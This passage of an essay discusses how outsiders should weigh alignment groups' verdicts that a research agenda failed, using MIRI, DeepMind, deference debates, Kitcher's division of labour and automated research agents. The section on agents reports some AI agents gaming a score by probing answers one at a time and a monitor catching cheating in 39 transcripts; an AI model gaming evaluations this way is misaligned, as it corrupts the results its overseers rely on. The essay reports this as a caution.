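Another commenter still believed in aiming for deep scientific understanding, and argued that Newton and Darwin could never have justified their work by predicting its benefits within ten years. He felt that "everyone sure seems to have given up", including the older generation around MIRI. Either a cascade or a series of separate disappointments could give someone inside the field that impression. Someone else replied that many researchers had not given up, but believed that modest measures could reduce the danger substantially.

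A member of OpenAI's interpretability team also made a personal case for continuing the ambitious work. This dissent seems to deserve full weight, although people who work on a method have the usual reasons to defend it. A critic replied that a large model contains far too much detail for any human to understand completely, and that the more modest versions of the goal were hard to distinguish from the pragmatic approach. But the critic liked most of the research and wanted it to continue, so the two may have disagreed more about how to describe the goal than about what to do next.

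*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, objects more sharply, calling the pragmatic view "quietly broken" and telling researchers to "either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric." An outsider can assess this argument without asking who else agrees with it, an advantage arguments have over verdicts.

Retrospectives are easier to miscount. Early in 2026 one writer asked whether the AI safety community had already lost, and gave as one reason for gloom that some of the more ambitious technical research plans had not worked out. A reader who already knew about DeepMind's change of direction should not lower their estimate again because it reappears in such a list. A commenter added that the plan the writer described had belonged to only one part of the field.

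Later that year, someone responded at length to another retrospective on alignment and remarked that the idealised agents studied in theoretical work had gone "off the rails". They labelled this an "uninformed take" in the section heading. That admission is helpful because it lets outsiders know they should give the remark almost no weight as a further verdict on agent foundations.

### Assumptions that groups share

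Groups can make the same mistake without copying each other if they begin from the same assumption. Suppose several groups all believe that artificial general intelligence will arrive soon, and there is a 50% chance that they are wrong. If they are right, each would announce failure with probability 0.8 on an intractable approach and 0.2 on a tractable one. If they are wrong, they are in too much of a hurry, and each would give up with probability 0.8 in either case. The likelihood ratios are

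one verdict: 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 1.6

two verdicts: 0.8² / (0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.8²) ≈ 1.9

A third verdict raises the ratio to 1.97, and further verdicts cannot raise it above 2. In this example, the limit is 1 divided by the chance that the shared assumption is wrong. An outsider who ignored the shared assumption and multiplied ten ratios of 1.6 would get about 110.

MIRI's verdicts and DeepMind's call both assume that research needs to pay off soon. DeepMind's team wanted results within about ten years and especially valued work that could help within two to five. An outsider who expects the technology to take longer should discount both judgments, but DeepMind's less, because its team argued that quick feedback leads to better research even if the technology is 20 years away.

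Shared teachers and funders can have a similar effect. Students of the same supervisor may have learned to find the same results discouraging. A large funder that loses interest in an approach can cause several groups to stop in one year, and each may sincerely give a different reason. An outsider can ask who trained a group's leaders, who pays for the work, and which earlier announcements the leaders had read before deciding. In a field as small as alignment the answers will often overlap, so it is useful to estimate how much evidence remains after allowing for that.

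### An outside review of MIRI's older agenda

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published a personal assessment in 2017 of a central part of MIRI's Agent Foundations agenda, the search for a complete theory of good reasoning and decision-making. He estimated about a 10% chance that this work, if it reached maturity, would significantly help people build aligned AI.

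He gave reasons that other people could examine. He knew of no case in which a complete theory of this kind had helped anyone predict or fix problems in a real AI system. He also thought training AI to reason in ways humans approve of was more promising. Most AI researchers, including some who had looked closely at MIRI's approach, had not become strong advocates of it. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers to review five of MIRI's papers, and their opinions were mostly unfavourable.

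Dewey considered whether that lack of support might be misleading. Few philosophers had taken up MIRI's work on decision theory either, but he thought it was good, mainly because the very few who had seriously evaluated it thought so. He therefore asked whether AI researchers might also be ignoring good work because MIRI was outside academia and wrote in an unfamiliar style. He decided this was probably not the main explanation, since the reviewers had generally described the papers accurately and he knew his advisers' judgment well. In both cases he gave most weight to people who had examined the work and little to its popularity.

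His assessment was not fully independent. He had discussed the subject at length with MIRI, and its staff's optimism made him unwilling to go much below 10%. His preference for the alternative drew heavily on Paul Christiano's writing, so outsiders should not count his and Christiano's opinions of it as independent. One commenter worried that Christiano's approach looked better only because far fewer people had tried to criticise it.

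Dewey reviewed MIRI's older agenda, Agent Foundations, so his review is not a second verdict on the research that MIRI gave up in 2020. It is more useful as a comparison with MIRI's own later loss of faith in Agent Foundations. Soares had defended that work in reply to Dewey, so he was evidently not just copying a critic when he and Yudkowsky lost hope in it years later. They also had a different reason, since they doubted that the theory would produce results in time, while Dewey mainly doubted that it would fit real AI systems. A longer wait for artificial general intelligence would resolve their doubt but not his.

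## Deciding whether to defer, test or continue

Even after an outsider has assessed how reliable a group's verdict is, their own evidence may support a different conclusion. Deferring means adopting the group's judgment instead of that conclusion. In 2017, Gregory Lewis, who worked on the risk of biological catastrophes, and Yudkowsky published opposing advice about when to defer.

### The case for deferring

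Lewis (2017) argued in *In defence of epistemic modesty* that your own conviction should count for no more than that of another person equally well placed to judge. He imagines Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees and have heard all of each other's reasons. Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. A stranger who knew only this would say 60%, and Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say the same. If Adam gave his own view extra weight because he finds the shape of the leaves convincing, he would count the leaves twice, since his 80% already takes them into account.

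If the other person knows more, you should move further towards their view. Lewis compares an amateur to a sundial and an expert to an atomic clock: once you have read the clock, the sundial adds almost nothing. He also warns that showing the experts are biased is not enough to discount their view, because critics may have the same bias and the experts may still be more reliable, given how much more they know. An outsider who suspects a group of giving up too easily should therefore ask whether their own fondness for the agenda biases them at least as much.

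Lewis's advice leads to different conclusions about MIRI's two main claims. Only MIRI's staff had seen most of the 2017 research, so a modest outsider should largely accept that it was going badly. But many researchers elsewhere know about the alignment field as a whole, and plenty of them are more hopeful than MIRI, so the outsider should treat MIRI's pessimism about the field as one expert opinion among many.

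### The case for judging each case

Yudkowsky's loss of hope was part of MIRI's 2020 verdict, but his own advice would encourage outsiders to check that verdict. In *Living in an Inadequate World* (Yudkowsky, 2017), a chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, he argues that people should decide case by case whether to trust themselves over the experts, and check the results whenever they can. He describes getting this wrong in both directions. He once feared that his girlfriend had brain damage, though the emergency room staff seemed unconcerned, and it turned out to be her first migraine. Another time, a dermatologist's cream failed to cure his dandruff, and he assumed that little could be done. Eight years later he read online that a fungus often causes dandruff, ordered a stronger shampoo from abroad and largely got rid of it.

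He adds that choosing the right expert is far easier than becoming one, just as it is easier to pick the likely winner of a 50-kilometre race than to win it. He followed a dispute among economists and came to believe, without doing any original economics, that the Bank of Japan's policy was wrong. An outsider can do the same when insiders disagree in public, as they have over ARC's agenda.

Lewis and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about how often people can tell that the experts are wrong. Lewis thought even the best contrarians were wrong more often than right, and credited Yudkowsky's circle with one big success, on AI, and little else. Yudkowsky's reply to this kind of argument was that he had not seen modest people do any better. Neither had a proper record of predictions to settle the matter.

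Yudkowsky does defer to some people who have proved him wrong. He once spent about two months writing a lesson on sunk costs for discussion groups, although his colleague Anna Salamon had advised him to find some volunteers and improvise. The lesson failed badly when someone taught it. Afterwards he was much more hesitant to disagree with Salamon when she had already heard his reasons. He also resolved never to craft something carefully if he could improvise a version and test it at once. That resolution is probably more useful to an outsider than his deference to Salamon, because a quick test can reduce the need to know whom to trust.

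### Acting on one belief and reporting another

If everyone deferred, nobody would look for new evidence, and observers would find it hard to tell how many people had formed their own opinion. Lewis illustrates the second problem by adding Charlie, who thinks the tree is 40% likely to be an oak. The three original opinions average about 53%. But if Beatrice has already moved to 60% out of respect for Adam, and reports only that figure, the average becomes 60%. This small case of herding counts Adam's opinion one and a half times.

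Lewis proposes that people keep two estimates, one based on their own evidence and one that also allows for other people's opinions. They should usually publish the first and act on the second. A researcher might write, "My experiments suggest a 40% chance that this will work, but DeepMind has given up on it, so I would act as if the chance were 20%." Readers can then combine the 40% with DeepMind's verdict without counting the verdict twice.

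A commenter on Lewis's essay described an unpublished simulation of this conflict between individual and group accuracy. People guessed a cow's weight in turn, each mixing their own observation with the crowd's average so far. Individuals guessed best when the crowd's average made up about 78% of their guess, but the more they deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight. If people also reported their raw observations, anyone could average those instead and avoid the slowdown.

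A comment under *In defence of epistemic modesty distillation*, a shorter version of the essay, objects that experts on reasoning may believe some people should not always defer. A modest person ought then to defer to that belief. Lewis had acknowledged this problem and exempted beliefs about modesty itself, which he admitted was inelegant. His advice to report two estimates still holds, because it works however much a person defers.

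### When a verdict deserves deference

An outsider has most reason to defer if their work closely resembles what the group gave up. Someone who trains sparse autoencoders to detect harmful prompts should take DeepMind's verdict very seriously, but someone who uses them to explore strange behaviour in models has less reason to, because DeepMind's team still liked them for that purpose. A group also deserves more deference if it was known to be reluctant to stop, or if its members agree, especially if former members do too.

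It also helps if the group has shown its evidence, as DeepMind did, because outsiders then need to trust the group only about what it has kept private.

An outsider has less reason to defer when the group worked under a deadline or budget the outsider does not share, or when it condemns methods it never tried. A public split among insiders, like the one over ARC's agenda, is another reason to be cautious about deferring.

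The outsider may also have a result that the group has not seen. Lewis suggests showing such evidence to the experts, because if they hardly change their minds, it is probably weaker than it looks. He also passes on Pablo Stafforini's idea for settling disputes about such evidence. A contrarian and a sceptic choose an expert, pay them to read the contrarian's case and bet on whether the expert will change their mind, and the loser covers the fee. A funder who can't decide whether a dissenting researcher has found something important could try this for much less than a grant would cost.

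### Dividing researchers between approaches

Even when everyone accepts a verdict and agrees on the probabilities, they should not all do the same thing. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists in 1787 choosing between Lavoisier's new chemistry and the older theory that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston. An experiment by Lavoisier lowers the probability of the phlogiston theory from 51% to 49%. If every chemist followed the evidence, they would all change sides at once, and nobody would be left to work on a theory with almost an even chance of being right.

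Kitcher distinguishes between believing a theory and pursuing it. A researcher can believe that an approach will probably fail and still work on it because enough other people are working on the better one. He argues that this makes sense only for someone who cares about the whole community's success, since someone who wanted only to hold true beliefs themselves would pursue the likelier theory. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force could move the continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift, which turned out to be right. Kitcher is also glad that Joseph Priestley and a few others gave the phlogiston theory every chance to succeed, although they were wrong.

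His simplest model has N researchers and two methods. If n people use a method, its chance of success is

p(1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the chance it would have with unlimited workers and k measures how quickly extra workers help. The first few people add the most. The best division is the one where moving another person either way would bring no gain. If at most one method can succeed, this puts

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

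people on the stronger method. Dividing the work is worthwhile when ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN, so it makes most sense when there are many researchers, extra people help quickly, or the methods have similar prospects.

For example, suppose ten researchers can work on approach A, which has a 60% chance of being viable, or on approach B, which has only a 15% chance after a group announced that it had failed. Whether one is viable has no bearing on the other. If an approach is viable, n people succeed with probability 1 − 0.7ⁿ, so a person working alone has a 30% chance. With all ten on A, the chance of success is

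0.6 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) = 58.3%

With eight on A and two on B, A succeeds with probability 56.5% and B with probability 7.65%. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.565) × (1 − 0.0765) = 59.9%

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that at least one approach succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 58.3% |
| 9 | 1 | 59.5% |
| 8 | 2 | 59.9% |
| 7 | 3 | 59.5% |
| 6 | 4 | 58.3% |
| 5 | 5 | 56.2% |

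The best division, with eight people on A and two on B, gains only 1.6 percentage points over putting all ten on A. But those two people add 3.3 points by working on B and would add 1.8 by working on A, even though A is four times as likely to be viable.

If B had a 30% chance of success before the verdict, the best division of the ten researchers was seven on A and three on B. A verdict that halves B's chance should therefore move only one researcher from B to A. If all three leave because B will probably fail, they overlook how little three more people can add to A.

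Dividing the work stops helping if B's chance falls below about 6%. With seven researchers instead of ten, moving one to B makes practically no difference, and with fewer than seven, they should all work on A. All ten should also work on A if the problem is so hard that one person has only a 5% chance of succeeding with a viable approach. In that case, they succeed 24.1% of the time, and moving one of them to B lowers this to 22.8%.

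Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass of people. If B is hopeless with fewer than four, the best available division is six on A and four on B, which is no better than putting everyone on A. The value of dividing people also depends on how the approaches are related. If B can work only when A does, perhaps because both rely on the same assumption, eight and two gives 57.0%, which is worse than ten on A. If at most one can work, as in Kitcher's formula, seven and three is best and gives 64.9%.

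Kitcher shows that people who want credit for a discovery may leave a crowded method for one with fewer rivals, but that incentive would not move anyone from A to B here. If everyone on a successful approach has an equal chance of the credit, each of the ten people on A has a 5.8% chance, while someone who left to work alone on B would have a 4.5% chance. A funder who wanted two people on B would probably have to pay them to work on it.

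These figures depend on everyone knowing the odds and being equally talented. Kitcher also assumes that people can recognise a correct answer when they find one, which is harder to accept in alignment, where a failed method might look as if it had worked. He mentions that retraining is difficult, which is a reason to leave some experienced people on B, since they may add less to A than the model implies.

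### How long to keep an unlikely approach alive

Using a computer model, the philosopher Kevin Zollman found that when scientists have quick access to each other's results, they can abandon a good theory too early because they all see the same discouraging results at once. Communities can avoid this by sharing less information or by including people with extreme beliefs who will not give up easily. But if they do both, they may never agree on the truth. Zollman wrote in 2010 (quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*) that diversity should last long enough to stop people from discarding theories too quickly, but not so long that it keeps them from eventually agreeing.

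The evidence for limiting communication is too weak to make this a strong argument against announcing failures. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) found that the advantage of limiting communication depends heavily on the model's settings, and real communities seldom know which settings resemble their own. Zollman's historical example is also doubtful. In the mid-twentieth century, doctors dropped the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which later proved correct. A widely cited paper by Eddy Palmer supposedly persuaded them, but an analysis of medical literature from the decade before it suggests that they had already lost interest.

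The broader idea that a community benefits from trying different approaches for a while has more support. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many apparently unrelated habits help groups for this reason, including people's reluctance to change what they are doing. Using another model, *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) found that a mix of independent "mavericks" and followers was often ideal, partly because the mavericks spurred the followers to achieve more.

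Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, point out that the mechanisms that preserve diversity can also do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory. One remedy they favour is for funding bodies to coordinate what people work on. That seems better than hiding discouraging results, because a funder can keep two people on B for a fixed period and then review their progress, while everyone else knows why the previous group gave up.

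### What each outsider can do

A researcher on a similar approach should begin by asking the group for its failed attempts. This takes one email, and even a short reply may save months of repeated work. The next step is a small, decisive test, where at least one likely result would change the researcher's plans. Suppose a test of approach B succeeds 80% of the time if B is viable and 10% of the time if it is not. Success would raise the chance that B is viable from 15% to 59%, and the ten researchers in the example should then divide evenly. Failure would lower it to 4%, and they should all work on A. If the test required no time or resources, it would raise their overall chance of success from 59.9% to 61.6%, about as much as they gained from dividing the work in the first place.

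It is best to write down beforehand what would count as success. Otherwise a researcher attached to the approach can always find something encouraging in a bad result.

Researchers working on different approaches can usually continue as before. They mainly need to check whether their work shares an assumption with the failed agenda, because a shared assumption is how the failure could affect them.

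Funders have more options, since they can pay for other people's tests or for an attempt to rescue the agenda. A rescue makes most sense if poor execution was a likely cause of the failure and someone can name the mistakes they would correct. Some of MIRI's staff wanted to attempt a rescue in 2020, but a funder would have needed to know which mistakes they would correct. If nobody can say what they would do differently, the funder would do better to pay for a new approach. Any rescue grant should have a fixed length.

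A newcomer loses less by switching than anyone else, and should usually switch if the verdict against an approach is strong and no experienced people remain to teach it. But testing the approach for a few weeks is also a reasonable way to learn how to do research, and any surprising result may be new to the group.

### Cheaper tests with AI agents

AI research agents have made some of these tests much cheaper. In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave an open alignment problem to nine agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The problem was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, which resembles people trying to supervise an AI smarter than they are. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

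Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, working a combined 800 hours. Their computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, not including the researchers' work building the test.

The agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Verdicts on untried ideas often rest largely on expert pessimism, and here the experts could test theirs for the price of a small grant. The agents also made faster progress when each was told to start in a different direction. Without that instruction, they soon converged on a few ideas, much like the chemists in Kitcher's story.

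Agents keep a record of everything they try, including failures. If a group used them for much of its research, it could publish these logs with its verdict, and outsiders could see the failed attempts that groups normally keep to themselves. The logs can also help distinguish a bad idea from a bad attempt at it. Wen and colleagues give the example of a training run that fails for a technical reason. A search based only on scores might drop the whole direction, while an agent that reads the logs can fix the settings and try again.

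An inexpensive test can still make an approach look better or worse than it is. Some agents cheated, for instance by changing one answer at a time and watching the score to work out which were correct. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, they found no improvement beyond random noise, although they suspected they had not applied it well. Some other directions mostly failed on the small models but might work on larger ones. So an outsider should not abandon an approach to large models just because an agent could not make it work on a small one.

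In August 2026, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* described a larger experiment on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' methods outscored those of 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed 20%. But the humans could not revise their proposals after seeing the results, while the agents made more than 150 attempts in one run. The comparison is therefore better evidence that many attempts help than it is of how good anyone's first idea was.

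The agents mostly improved on published methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same published technique. That is encouraging for revisiting sparse autoencoders, which have a large literature, but MIRI's 2017 research left much less for an agent to build on. A monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, so people who use agents to test an abandoned agenda need to check the successes carefully.

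All these results come from problems where a computer can score an attempt. DeepMind's test of harmful prompts is one, and an agent could try hundreds of new autoencoder designs on it. ARC's agenda partly fits, because researchers can measure how well a method predicts what a small network will do. A mathematical conjecture also fits if software can check the proof. But MIRI wanted to become less confused about how minds work, and nobody has a way to score that. Agents could still write the programs and work out the mathematics, but people would have to judge whether the results made anything clearer.

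Wen and colleagues expect that the hardest part of alignment research will increasingly be designing good tests rather than thinking of ideas and trying them. If they are right, an outsider who still believes in an abandoned agenda could help it most by finding a way to measure its progress.

### Verdicts based on old costs

A group that gave up several years ago may have been right about the resources its research would have required then. In its review of 2018, MIRI blamed part of its slow progress on the ordinary difficulties of software development, and AI agents can now do much of that work. Anyone relying on MIRI's 2020 verdict therefore needs to know how much of the delay came from writing programs and how much from not knowing which programs to write, but MIRI published too little for outsiders to tell.

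Soares's complaint was that the work was too slow for the time remaining, and progress in AI changes both the speed of the work and the time remaining. The agents that speed up the research are also a sign that artificial general intelligence may be closer. An agenda that would have taken 20 years in 2020 and would take five now is still too slow for someone who expects to have only three.

Making researchers more productive can justify work on unlikely approaches, even when it helps every approach equally. Suppose agents doubled each researcher's chance of success on a viable approach in the earlier example, from 30% to 60%. The best division would change from eight people on A and two on B to six on A and four on B, and its advantage over putting everyone on A would grow from 1.6 percentage points to 5.6. Fewer people could test A thoroughly, so the others could do more good on B, even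 though B was no more likely to be viable than before.

### The complaint that MIRI discouraged newcomers

In the discussion under MIRI's 2024 update, one commenter said that MIRI had "severely demoralized" many young people who might have worked on alignment. The commenter argued that persuading people that a path to victory does not exist is an excellent way to block it. The one benefit the commenter saw was that many people had stopped looking to MIRI for a solution.

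Someone else replied that discouraging people would be right if the solutions really were out of reach. This person thought people should do what they think will work, and not continue a project they have lost faith in just to encourage others. The person also found MIRI's change of direction demoralizing, but planned to keep working and didn't blame MIRI. The MIRI employee who answered Wei Dai also wanted MIRI to say what it believed.

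The reply is right that groups should report their actual verdicts. If they softened them to keep up morale, outsiders could no longer learn much from them, and newcomers might spend years on work that the people who knew it best had privately given up on.

But the harm described in the complaint is real. In the earlier example, the chance of success falls from 59.9% to 58.3% if the two researchers on B join the others on A. If they get discouraged and leave the field instead, it falls to 56.5%. Nobody seems to have counted how many people left or stayed away because of MIRI, so the size of the loss is unknown.

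A group that reports failure can avoid discouraging others as much, without hiding anything, by saying what it still thinks is worth trying. DeepMind's team did this when it recommended further research on the limitations of sparse autoencoders. The commenter who estimated that only 10 to 20 people had tried an original line of attack wanted the field to support more people doing so, and feared that widespread hopelessness would make fewer people try. Another suggested training people for several years, as universities do, before giving up on human researchers. If Soares is right that hardly anyone works on the hard parts of alignment, a capable newcomer who did so would be unusually valuable.
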